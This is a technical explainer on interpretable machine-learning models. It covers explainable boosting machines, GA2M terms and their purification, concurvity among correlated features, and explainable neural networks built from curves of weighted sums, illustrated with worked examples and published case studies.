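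InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* lists a default learning rate of 0.04 and default maximums of 1,024 bins per feature for curves and 64 for surfaces. Since February 2024, the software has by default mixed the round-robin steps with greedy ones, which choose the most useful feature instead of the next in order. According to the documentation, this can change the learned curves as well as improve accuracy. Two EBMs trained on the same data with different versions of the library may therefore show different feature effects.

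By default, the software also fits the entire model 16 times on different random samples of the rows and averages the results, which is called outer bagging. In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain that outer bagging makes the curves smoother and supplies their error bars, which show the standard deviation across the fits. Wide bars often indicate a range with little data.

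Repeated fitting is slow, and no theory guarantees that the bars have the right width. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the EBM's growing sum of trees with a moving average. This lets them work out how each curve would vary between datasets and compute intervals from a single fit. On simulated data with 5 to 20 features, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from 250 refitted EBMs did so only 29% to 51% of the time.

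The comparison may be unfair to the ordinary EBM. Its mean squared error was 0.26 with five features and rose by only about 0.025 for every five features added, which suggests that most of the error was noise in the outcomes. Refitting shows how much a curve would move but doesn't measure how widely individual outcomes scatter around it. If the test counted noisy outcomes, the refitted intervals would have missed most of them even if they described the curves well.

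### Reading one prediction

To explain a prediction, the software lists each term's value for that case. For the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the running example, a perfect GA2M gives:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| x1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | −0.75 |
| x1 and x3 together | 0.5 |
| Prediction | 1.25 |

The sum is exact, whereas LIME's surrogate predicted 1.58 for this case at its default width without binning. But a contribution, like LIME's coefficient for a bin, is not a slope. The contribution of x2 is negative, although a small increase in x2 would raise the prediction. Only the heat map shows the effect of changing x3. At x1 = 0.5, moving x3 from 0.5 to 1 raises the surface from 0.5 to 1 and the prediction by the same amount.

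When the model predicts a probability, its terms usually add up to the log-odds. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives an example from a small model of survival on the Titanic with a constant and three pair terms. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the total comes from the term for age and ticket class, which is strongly negative for adults in third class.

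Insurers often use a logarithmic link instead, which turns the sum into a product. A term of 0.2 then multiplies the expected cost of a claim by e^0.2, an increase of about 22%. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, fitted EBMs with this link to accident-damage claims from 2012 to 2021. One heat map showed larger claims for very young drivers with very old cars. When it included pairs of features, the EBM predicted claim sizes about as accurately as XGBoost.

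Krúpová and colleagues also compared the EBM's terms with SHAP values. For an EBM without pairs, the SHAP values matched the curves, apart from small differences caused by the choice of background data. When a model contains interactions, ordinary SHAP values divide each interaction among its features, so the reader cannot see which features act together. A version of SHAP with separate values for pairs recovers the terms of a GA2M exactly. For an XGBoost model of the same claims, however, a full explanation of one prediction included interactions among up to eight features.

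### Changing the model by hand

Because a GA2M is a sum of separate terms, experts can object to one term and keep the rest. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) used this property to design a controller for an offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm pays when a departure from its scheduled output unbalances the grid, and can earn money when the departure helps. A neural network had learned by trial and error when to depart from the schedule. Bruninx and colleagues trained an EBM with five curves and ten surfaces to imitate the network.

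If the farm had already deviated from its schedule, one of the curves made it keep deviating in the same direction. This made sense if the farm had reduced its output on purpose, but not if the wind forecast had been wrong. The researchers replaced the curve with a surface that also accounted for the forecast error. Their final controller had one curve and six surfaces, and they trained it to give more weight to valuable decisions. In simulations using six months of real data, the neural network reduced the farm's imbalance costs by 93%, the full EBM by 89% and the final controller by 82%. The researchers accepted a smaller reduction than the full EBM's in exchange for a controller in which an expert could defend every term.

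The terms of the final controller can also explain a single decision. In one case, the controller lowered the farm's output by 35.2 MW. A strongly negative electricity price contributed most to this reduction, while another term raised output because the forecast surplus on the grid was only moderate.

Some changes to a model do not require retraining. Bosschieter and colleagues, who modelled pregnancy complications using records of 158,629 births, suggest including sensitive features such as race during training and then flattening their curves before anyone uses the model. Leaving race out of the training data would not necessarily remove bias, because other features are correlated with it.

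InterpretML provides tools to delete a term, rescale it, or make a curve monotonic (always rising or always falling). Its documentation recommends making curves monotonic after training, because doing so during training may lead the model to learn the forbidden pattern through a correlated feature, which hides the problem. Changing a feature's curve doesn't change the surfaces for its pairs, so the feature can still have an unwanted effect through them.

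Researchers have also applied EBMs in the physical sciences. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) applies them to images of ultracold atoms. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies them to lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes.

### Smoother curves and simpler surfaces

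Being able to plot a term does not guarantee that anyone can make sense of it. Koike complains that the surfaces of EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours that experts cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), allows each surface only one peak or valley with elliptical contours:

sij = a·exp(−d²/2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance from the centre, measured in units of the ellipse's width in that direction. Training finds the height, centre, tilt and widths, and selects the two features. The widths can differ on opposite sides of the centre, so the hill may be steeper on one side. BAM has no separate stage for single-feature curves, but a term can end up using the same feature twice.

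Koike tested BAM with 15 terms on six datasets. For hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with five pairs per feature, the default in the version Koike used. The dataset has 13 features, so the EBM with pairs has 13 curves and 65 surfaces. On California house prices, BAM was slightly less accurate than even the EBM without pairs (an error of 0.589 against 0.550).

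A single hill or valley suits some interactions better than others. It cannot form the saddle 2·x1·x3, so BAM would need at least two terms for the only interaction in the running example. Koike compares plots to argue that BAM is readable, but does not test whether people understand BAM's plots better.

Hu and colleagues aim for accuracy instead. Their method, GAMI-Lin-T, has the same formula as an EBM, but its trees fit a sloping line or a flexible curve in each leaf rather than a constant. After fitting the pairs, it returns to the single-feature curves, searches for pairs again, and repeats these stages until neither improves the model.

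This second change matters most when features are correlated, because the first stage then absorbs part of the interactions into the curves. Hu and colleagues compare the problem to a regression with two correlated features, where fitting one first and then fitting the other to the residuals gives biased results. They simulated 50,000 cases with 45 interacting pairs and noise with a variance of 0.25, which is the lowest mean squared error that could be expected from any model. Going from independent features to a correlation of 0.5 raised the EBM's error from 0.320 to 0.891 and GAMI-Lin-T's from 0.307 to 0.318.

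The difference was much smaller on real data. Hu and colleagues at Wells Fargo predicted which of a million mortgages would run into trouble. GAMI-Lin-T gave a troubled loan a higher risk than a sound one 85.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the EBM and 86.1% for XGBoost.

Other successors replace the trees with small neural networks. All of these models keep the GA2M formula, so a reader still cannot rely on a plotted term alone to show the effect of its features, because different sets of curves and surfaces can sometimes give the same predictions.

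### Interactions among three features

A GA2M cannot represent an interaction among three features, whether it uses trees, ellipses or networks. Suppose the running example had another term, x1·x2·x3. With independent features, this term averages to zero over any one of the three, so the best GA2M would have the same curves and surfaces as before. It would miss 1 of the 8 units of variance, and its plots would not show that anything was missing.

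Hu and colleagues simulated a similar case, with two three-way interactions among independent features. The part of the outcome that pairs of features could not capture had a variance of about 0.3, and the noise added 0.25, so no GA2M could have an error much below 0.55. With 500,000 cases, the EBM came close to this limit, at 0.570, while XGBoost reached 0.337. An analyst can look for such a gap by training an unrestricted model on the same data and comparing the errors, although a gap could also come from a pair that FAST missed.

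Correlation between features makes three-way interactions less of a problem, because the curves and surfaces then capture part of their effect. When Hu and colleagues gave the features a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Lin-T reached an error of 0.337, lower than XGBoost's 0.386. The EBM's error, however, rose to 0.764.

InterpretML also accepts terms with three or more features, but its plots then no longer show the whole model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the software does not draw these terms in its global explanations. An analyst could draw a three-feature term as a row of heat maps, each at a different value of the third feature, but 20 features form 1,140 possible triples.

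## How far the plotted terms of a GA2M can be trusted

The best-known argument for GA2M comes from a model of pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But one of the other models, a set of readable rules learned from the data, included a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could check what else they had learned, so the project used logistic regression instead.

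The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, without the treatment that kept their risk low.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 pairs chosen from the 1,035 possible. On held-out patients its AUC was 0.858, meaning that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 85.8% of the time. A random forest reached 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. With only about 470 deaths in the test set, these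 small differences could partly be chance, but the GA2M was at least not worse than the other two.

### What the pneumonia plots revealed

The GA2M learned the asthma pattern too, and its plot for asthma shows that having asthma lowers the predicted risk. The plot does not show why. That explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, and Caruana and colleagues had known about the problem since the 1990s.

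Two patterns that the earlier project had missed are better evidence for the method. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. In each case a doctor questioned the pattern because it was surprising, so doctors would probably not notice a wrong curve that matched their expectations.

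The curve for heart rate showed a fault in the records. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, but hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or not measured. If a hospital entered a healthy patient's true rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any data. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing the distribution of the data beside each curve, which would make such a gap visible.

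Checking every plot becomes impractical for larger models. The same researchers trained a GA2M with 3,956 features and over 4,400 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined it by listing, for individual patients, the terms that raised the predicted risk the most. These lists help a doctor understand a prediction, but a pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed if its term rarely ranked near the top.

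### Editing a term

An expert can repair the pneumonia model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not shift the average risk score.

Deleting the asthma term removes asthma's effect from the prediction, which still understates asthmatic patients' risk if they would do worse than others without intensive care. Redrawing the term requires a number for that extra risk, which is hard to estimate from the data when most asthmatic patients received intensive care. The held-out asthmatic patients received it too, so a corrected model would probably look less accurate in a test.

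Other terms may also contain part of the pattern. For example, the pneumonia data has a separate feature for wheezing, and many people with asthma wheeze. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features, so the unwanted effect could reappear in those curves.

### Identical predictions from different terms

Even when nothing is wrong with the data, a model's terms are not unique. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3, the total stays the same if any multiple of x1 moves from its own curve into the surface it shares with x3, but the plots change:

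| Version | Curve for x1 | Surface for x1 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 2·x1·x3 |
| B | 0 (flat) | 2·x1·x3 + x1 |
| C | −x1 | 2·x1·x3 + 2·x1 |

Someone looking only at the curve for x1 would conclude that x1 raises the prediction in version A, has no effect in B, and lowers it in C. The three versions make identical predictions, so we can't choose between them by testing their accuracy.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, found such misplaced effects in trained models. They used a version of XGBoost with at most two features per tree, which has the same form as a GA2M but does not fit the single-feature curves first. On California house prices, the model's surface for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean.

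Their remedy, purification, moves every single-feature effect out of the surfaces and into the curves. It works on surfaces made of flat cells, such as those of an EBM:

1. Treat the surface as a table, with a row for each bin of one feature and a column for each bin of the other.
2. Take the weighted mean of each row, subtract it from the cells in that row, and add it to the first feature's curve at that bin.
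3. Do the same for the columns and the second feature's curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column averages zero, then move the mean of each curve into the constant.

Suppose that x1 and x3 can only be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The surface in version B is then:

| | x3 = −1 | x3 = 1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| x1 = 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

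Moving the row means into the flat curve for x1 turns that curve into x1. The remaining cells are 2, −2, −2 and 2, or 2·x1·x3, and their columns already average zero. The result is version A, and starting from version C would give the same result.

With equal weights, one round is enough. Even when the weights differed, nearly all the movement happened in the first round in tests on random tables. Purification never changes a prediction, but it can make a curve more jagged because it moves noise from the surfaces into the curve.

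GA2M fits the curves before the surfaces, which leaves less to purify, but the amount left is not always small. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that interacts with many other features. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) describes purification as part of EBM training, so EBM users normally see purified terms.

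### The choice of weights

The row means in step 2 depend on how common each cell is. Suppose that 80% of cases now have x3 = 1, whatever their x1. The row means become −2.2 and 2.2, and the purified curve is 2.2·x1. If 80% have x3 = −1 instead, the same model's purified curve is −0.2·x1, which slopes the other way. Two hospitals that share a model but treat different patients could therefore see different purified curves, each correct for its own population.

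Correlation matters too. Let x1 and x3 be standard normal features with a correlation of ρ, as in the earlier comparison of partial dependence and ALE. Purification must move some amount a·(x1² − 1) + a·(x3² − 1) from the surface 2·x1·x3 into the curves. Among cases with a given x3, the product 2·x1·x3 averages 2ρ·x3², and x1² − 1 averages ρ²·(x3² − 1). After the constant 2ρ comes off, the remaining surface averages zero only if

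a = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, a is about 0.98, so x3 gets a parabola as its main effect. The variance of the surface is 0.3, compared with 4 when the features are independent. A reader who saw only the purified plots might think that x1 and x3 hardly interact, although the formula of f has not changed.

Lengerich and colleagues tried three weightings. The first counts every cell equally, including combinations that never occur. The second weights each cell by its number of training rows, which is unreliable where rows are scarce, and the third adds the two together. They consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but nobody knows it exactly. In models trained on data about defendants in Florida, the choice of weighting noticeably changed the strength of the main effects. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the distribution of the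 observed data by convention. A shared convention makes plots comparable, as long as whoever publishes a curve also names the population used for the weighting.

### Effects that correlated features can exchange

Purification has a single answer only if the data cover the possible combinations of feature values. For features with a limited range, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* requires the probability density to stay above some positive minimum everywhere in that range. When features are strongly correlated, large regions contain almost no data, and effects can then shift from one feature's curve to another's.

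If x2 were an exact copy of x1, the sums x1, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 would give the same prediction for every real case. Statisticians call this concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as a situation where a sum of curves of other features can approximate a curve of one feature. A model can then add any multiple of that curve and subtract the same multiple of the sum, with almost no change to its predictions on real data. Purification cannot undo this, because it only moves effects from surfaces to curves.

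Concurvity can be present without showing up in a table of correlations. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a standard normal feature and its absolute value, which are uncorrelated even though a V-shaped curve of the first reproduces the second exactly. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that very flexible curves can create concurvity in any finite dataset by passing through all the data points.

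Because an EBM divides a shared effect almost evenly between correlated features, each feature looks less important than the group. Bosschieter, França and colleagues propose measuring a group's importance by adding its members' contributions for each case, then averaging the absolute values of these sums. For a feature and its exact copy, this gave about twice the importance of either one. If two correlated features have opposite effects, their contributions largely cancel, and the group can be less important than either member. An analyst can compute group importance without retraining the model, but has to decide which features belong together.

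Siems and colleagues try to prevent concurvity during training. They minimise

(prediction error) + λ · (average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all these correlations are zero, no curve can be a sum of the others. The method needs a model that gradient descent can train, so they used neural additive models, which have a small neural network for each curve, and not the boosted trees of an EBM.

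On California house prices, 60 networks were trained from random starting points with the penalty and 60 without. Without it, the curves for population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty made both curves small and reduced how much the importance of most features varied between runs, but it raised the typical prediction error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, it made each network rely on one of the two, and which one differed between runs. The plots of a single network would not show this difference.

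Zhang and colleagues show that the penalty can also leave curves related in ways that an ordinary correlation does not detect. The penalty does not cover surfaces, which Siems and colleagues left for future work.

If two features are interchangeable, it is impossible to determine from the data which one matters, whatever penalty is used. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depends directly on a feature x5, which is nearly the square of another feature, x3. A model that used x5 had a typical error of 0.528, and a model that used x3 instead had an error of 0.539, when noise alone accounts for 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several accurate models to compare, since an expert may know which feature plausibly has the effect. They think a single model may be enough for someone who only wants to automate a decision predictably.

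### Disagreement among algorithms

How an algorithm builds its curves also affects what they show. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for additive models without pairwise terms on ten datasets. An EBM, an additive version of XGBoost, smooth splines and FLAM, which favours flat curves with few jumps, had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their plots differed much more.

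In a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, a model built with splines gave race a strong effect on the predicted risk of reoffending. A greedy variant of the EBM, which always improves the most useful feature next, gave race almost no effect. The two models had nearly the same AUC, at 0.743 and 0.745 respectively. An auditor who saw only the second model might conclude that the data contained no racial pattern, when the model could have captured the pattern through features correlated with race. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for bias with algorithms that spread effects over many features.

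They also report that the greedy variant predicted less well for some minorities. In census data on income, its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for people in the category "Other". This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the plots, because that group had only 271 members and, among the Florida defendants, the greedy variant did better than the ordinary EBM for some small groups and worse for others.

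An intensive care dataset shows the advantage of curves that can jump. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen to the blood. The EBM's curve for it drops sharply at 332, the average value. Doctors often skip this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average. The splines could not follow the drop and were distorted between 300 and 600, where they underestimated the risk.

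Jumps are harder to interpret when their cause is unknown. In the same data, the EBM's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes jumps in its curves to treatment at clinical cut-offs. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175, so the algorithm itself can produce sudden steps. Caruana and colleagues were rightly cautious about the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model. They considered retirement and different treatment of the very old as possible causes, but also overfitting, and proposed checking whether the later jump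 reappeared in another sample.

In a wider test with artificial outcomes, each algorithm tended to recover the curves best when a model of its own kind had generated them. Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 by its worst result across five kinds of generating model. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. The researchers, who include one of the inventors of GA2M, recommend tree-based models overall, but the EBM was barely ahead of splines on this measure.

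An EBM's error bars do not capture these differences. The bars measure variation between refits, and a bias of the algorithm appears in every refit. Fang and colleagues compute intervals faster, but they assume that the outcome is a sum of single-feature curves plus noise.

An analyst can find which curves to investigate by fitting the model again with a second algorithm and plotting both sets of curves together. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) did this with four ways of fitting an additive model and found close agreement, even between the smooth curves of neural networks and the stepped curves of trees. It concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging. It makes an exception for strongly correlated features, because the data cannot determine their curves.

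Agreement between algorithms is weaker evidence, because they all learn from the same records. In the pneumonia project, the rules, the logistic regression and the GA2M all learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

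## Explainable neural networks and curves of weighted sums

A GA2M is readable because each of its terms has at most two features, but this also prevents it from representing an interaction among three. The explainable neural network (xNN) of Vaughan and colleagues can represent such interactions because each of its terms is a function of a weighted sum of any number of features, such as 0.9·x1 + 0.4·x3. Each term can still be plotted as a curve on an ordinary graph, with the weighted sum on the horizontal axis.

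The model is much older than the network. Friedman, who later introduced the partial dependence plot, and Stuetzle published it in 1981 as projection pursuit, which Hu and colleagues describe as an exploratory tool. Statisticians also call it an additive index model. In the xNN's version, the formula is

f(x) = μ + γ1·h1(z1) + … + γK·hK(zK)

where zk = βk1·x1 + … + βkp·xp is a weighted sum of the p features, hk is a curve, γk is the weight of that curve, and μ is a constant. A curve applied to a weighted sum is a ridge function. Its value stays the same wherever the sum does: (x1 + x3)², for example, is 4 whether x1 and x3 are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. A plain additive model is the special case in which each sum contains a single feature.

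Vaughan and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that a model of this form, with enough curves, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

### How the network works

In an ordinary neural network, every node passes its output to every node in the next layer, so the features mix again at each step. An xNN mixes them only once:

1. The projection layer has K nodes. Each node computes one weighted sum of the features and does nothing else to it.
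2. Each sum goes to its own subnetwork, a small neural network that takes in one number and returns one number. The subnetwork is the curve. No connections run between subnetworks.
3. The combination layer multiplies the output of each subnetwork by its weight γ and adds up the results.

In simulations, Vaughan and colleagues found that small subnetworks, with two hidden layers of 12 and 6 nodes, were enough, and that the exact size had little effect on accuracy or readability.

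Older methods for fitting index models alternated between adjusting the curves and adjusting the weights in the sums, which was very slow on large datasets, according to *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2019). An xNN learns both at once by gradient descent on small batches of rows, like other neural networks. The outcomes it is trained on can come from real data or, if the xNN is to serve as a surrogate, from another model's predictions.

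Left alone, training would give every sum a little of every feature. Vaughan and colleagues therefore add two penalties and minimise

(prediction error) + λ1 · (sum of all |β|) + λ2 · (sum of all |γ|)

The first penalty pushes feature weights towards zero, so each sum contains only a few features. The second removes whole curves, which lets the analyst start with more subnetworks than the model needs.

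A network can lower the second penalty without changing its predictions by halving γ and doubling the height of the curve. Yang and colleagues prevent this by scaling each curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. Because gradient descent shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, they also rank the curves by weight and keep only the top ones that together account for 95% or 99% of the total weight.

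### Two displays of one network

Vaughan and colleagues draw a trained network in two ways. In the display by curve, each row shows one curve next to a bar chart of the feature weights in its sum. In the display by feature, each row shows the effect of varying one feature while the others stay at zero, with a dotted line for each curve's response and a solid line for the total. If the analyst has standardised the features, zero is each feature's average.

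Their first example has five features and an outcome that is the sum of a line in x1, a parabola in x2 and a cubic in x3. They trained an xNN with five subnetworks on it. The display by curve showed the line, the parabola and the cubic, each with a bar for only the correct feature. It also showed two curves that the penalty had flattened to zero. The display by feature showed the same three shapes for x1, x2 and x3, and flat lines for x4 and x5.

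Each solid line shows a single slice through the function, whereas a partial dependence plot, which looks similar, shows an average. For the function x1·x2² with independent standard normal features, the partial dependence of x1 is a line with slope 1, because x2² averages 1. The xNN's line for x1 is flat, because it is drawn with x2 set to 0.

### The two simulations

The function in the first of Vaughan and colleagues' larger tests resembles the running example:

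y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2² + 0.5·x3·x4 + 0.3·x5² + noise

A sixth feature had no effect. At first sight an xNN cannot represent the product x3·x4, since it only adds up curves. But a product is a difference of two squares. For the interaction in the running example,

2·x1·x3 = ½(x1 + x3)² − ½(x1 − x3)²

Training produced this solution. Five of the network's 20 subnetworks remained active: a line for x1, a parabola each for x2 and x5, and two parabolas that both used x3 and x4. The weights of x3 and x4 were equal in one of these two parabolas and had opposite signs in the other. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.0028, of which noise accounted for 0.0025.

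The lines for x3 and x4 were flat in the display by feature, because the product of the two features is zero whenever one of them is zero. An analyst who looked only at this display would wrongly dismiss both features, as they would with a partial dependence plot. The display by curve shows the interaction, but readers will recognize it only if they know that two parabolas opening in opposite directions can add up to a product.

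The second test used a function that a few ridge functions cannot reproduce exactly, exp(x1)·sin(x2), with two irrelevant features. The error was 0.0122 against a floor of 0.01. The excess of 0.0022 is less than half a percent of the function's variance. The network used two curves, one of −0.43·x1 + 0.33·x2 and one of 0.46·x1 + 0.34·x2. (Another subnetwork gave x3 a small weight, but its curve was flat, so the weight had no effect.)

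Vaughan and colleagues use the two tests to illustrate their distinction between recoverability and explainability. The first network recovered the process behind the data, while the second gave a complete description of only its own calculation. They regard the distinction as a spectrum, and add that recovery is not always desirable, because a simpler additive account may be easier to understand if the true process is very complicated.

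That is a reasonable defence of approximation, but it sets a low standard for an explanation. A reader who saw the second network's two curves would be unlikely to guess that x1 multiplies the effect of x2 by an exponential factor. The tests also used at most six features and did not involve human readers. Vaughan and colleagues left accuracy comparisons with other kinds of model to later work.

### One function, several sets of curves

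The running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3, has an exact xNN with four curves: a line for x1, a parabola for x2 and the two parabolas for the product. But x1 is also half of (x1 + x3) plus half of (x1 − x3), so the two parabolas can absorb it:

| Weighted sum | Four curves | Three curves |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | none |
| x2 | x2² | x2² |
| u = x1 + x3 | ½·u² | ½·u² + ½·u |
| v = x1 − x3 | −½·v² | −½·v² + ½·v |

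Both networks compute f exactly, but a reader can see that x1 has an effect of its own more easily in the first. In the second, x1 appears only in combination with x3, and its own effect is a slight sideways shift in two parabolas.

The penalties make the less readable version, which has three curves, more likely. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the weights γ add up to 4.6 in the three-curve version and 5.2 in the four-curve version. The three-curve version also has fewer feature weights to penalise.

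The product can be written in infinitely many ways. For example, it also equals ¼(2·x1 + x3)² − ¼(2·x1 − x3)². A reader of the bars for this version might think that x1 counts twice as much as x3, although swapping the two leaves the product unchanged. The solid lines in the display by feature do not have this problem, because they depend only on f and are therefore the same for every version.

Some of this freedom is trivial, because doubling the weights in a sum and stretching the curve to match leaves the model's output unchanged, as does flipping the signs of the weights and reflecting the curve. *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* (2014) rules out such cases by requiring the absolute weights in each sum to add up to 1 and, for some shapes of curve, the first nonzero weight to be positive.

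The rest of the freedom needs a theorem. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proves when an index model has only one set of curves. In the full form that Yang and colleagues restate, there are three conditions:

- At most one curve is a straight line, and its weights are orthogonal to those of every other curve. (Two sets of weights are orthogonal if multiplying them feature by feature and adding up the products gives zero.)
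- At most one curve is a parabola.
- No weighted sum is a combination of the others.

The four-curve version breaks all of them. The line for x1 is not orthogonal to the sums that contain x1, there are three parabolas, and four sums of three features cannot be independent. The three-curve version breaks only the condition on parabolas, but that is enough to allow other versions. Define

p = 0.71·x2 + 0.5·(x1 + x3) and q = 0.71·x2 − 0.5·(x1 + x3)

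where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. Then p² + q² equals x2² + ½(x1 + x3)², and p − q equals x1 + x3. So the curves p² + ½·p and q² − ½·q can replace the ones for x2 and u. In the new display x2 shares both curves with x1 and x3, although it interacts with neither.

Parabolas are special because a sum of squares, like a circle, is unchanged by rotation. Yuan shows that when a model has several parabolas, its other curves and their weights can still be unique, so only the parabolas are ambiguous. But an xNN needs two parabolas to represent a product of two features, which is the simplest interaction.

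### Orthogonal weights

Yang and colleagues redesigned the xNN to have fewer equivalent versions. They require the weights of different curves to be orthogonal and penalise curves that bend sharply. They prove that a model with orthogonal weights may contain several parabolas and still be unique, as long as their curvatures differ and no more than one curve is a straight line.

The running example narrowly fails this test. With each set of weights scaled to length 1, the three parabolas have coefficients of 1, 1 and −1, and the two equal coefficients allow the rotation above. If the function contained 3·x2² instead of x2², the coefficients would be 3, 1 and −1 and the display would be unique. That display would not be the most readable one, however, because two of the parabolas would absorb x1, whose line is not orthogonal to either of them.

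Yang and colleagues compared the original and constrained xNNs on six simulated functions of ten correlated features. On one function, the original represented a single sine curve as two similar curves. On another, it mixed a linear term into the other curves. The constrained version avoided both faults with little loss of accuracy. With 10,000 cases and noise that contributed an error of 1, its error on the first function was 1.004, against 1.005 for the original. At that sample size, it compared least well with the original on the sixth function, where its error was 1.027 against 1.003.

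### A product of three features

The xNN's advantage over GA2M should be clearest for x1·x2·x3, the three-way term that no GA2M can represent. An xNN can represent the product exactly with four cubic curves:

24·x1·x2·x3 = (x1 + x2 + x3)³ − (−x1 + x2 + x3)³ − (x1 − x2 + x3)³ − (x1 + x2 − x3)³

With all three features equal to 1, for example, the right-hand side is 27 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 24.

Few people could interpret the result. The display by curve would show four cubics of the same shape, one rising and three falling. Each would have equal-sized bars for all three features, and only the signs of the bars would differ between curves. The display would not show the most important fact about the function, that it is zero whenever any feature is zero. At x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and x3 = 0, one curve adds 2.67 to the prediction, another subtracts 2.67, and the other two are zero.

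The size of the curves isn't very informative either. For independent standard normal features, each of the four curves has a variance of 0.70, for a total of 2.8, but the product of the features has a variance of only 1 because the curves partly cancel when added. In the display by feature, two rising and two falling dotted lines also cancel, so all three features appear to have no effect.

More complicated functions need more curves. *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (Phan, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with the same form as the xNN under another name. It proves that the model's error falls at least as fast as M^(−s/(N−1)), where M is the number of curves, N the number of features and s the number of continuous derivatives of the true function. No sum of ridge functions (curves of weighted sums) can do better in general. With ten features and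 two derivatives, halving this bound takes about 23 times as many curves.

Phan and colleagues recommend such models when interactions involve many features, lie along a few directions, or are unknown in advance. When a few pairs of features dominate, they consider models that include pairs explicitly more directly interpretable. They concede that each feature's contribution can't be plotted when the model mixes features, and they use the weights mainly to rank features and find important combinations.

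A weighted sum can be the natural way to describe an effect. If a borrower's risk depends on the logarithm of total debt, and the data list two debts, x1 and x2, separately, an xNN needs only one curve, with total debt, x1 + x2, on the horizontal axis. A GA2M needs two curves and a surface. But training can also produce sums such as 0.46·age + 0.34·income, a quantity that nobody has a name for.

### Adaptive xNNs

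*Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (Chen, Vaughan and colleagues, 2020), by the xNN's designers, fits a model in two stages to separate single-feature effects from the rest. The first stage uses only networks with one curve per feature. The second fits xNNs to the remaining structure and keeps the first stage fixed, because an xNN could otherwise absorb the single-feature curves.

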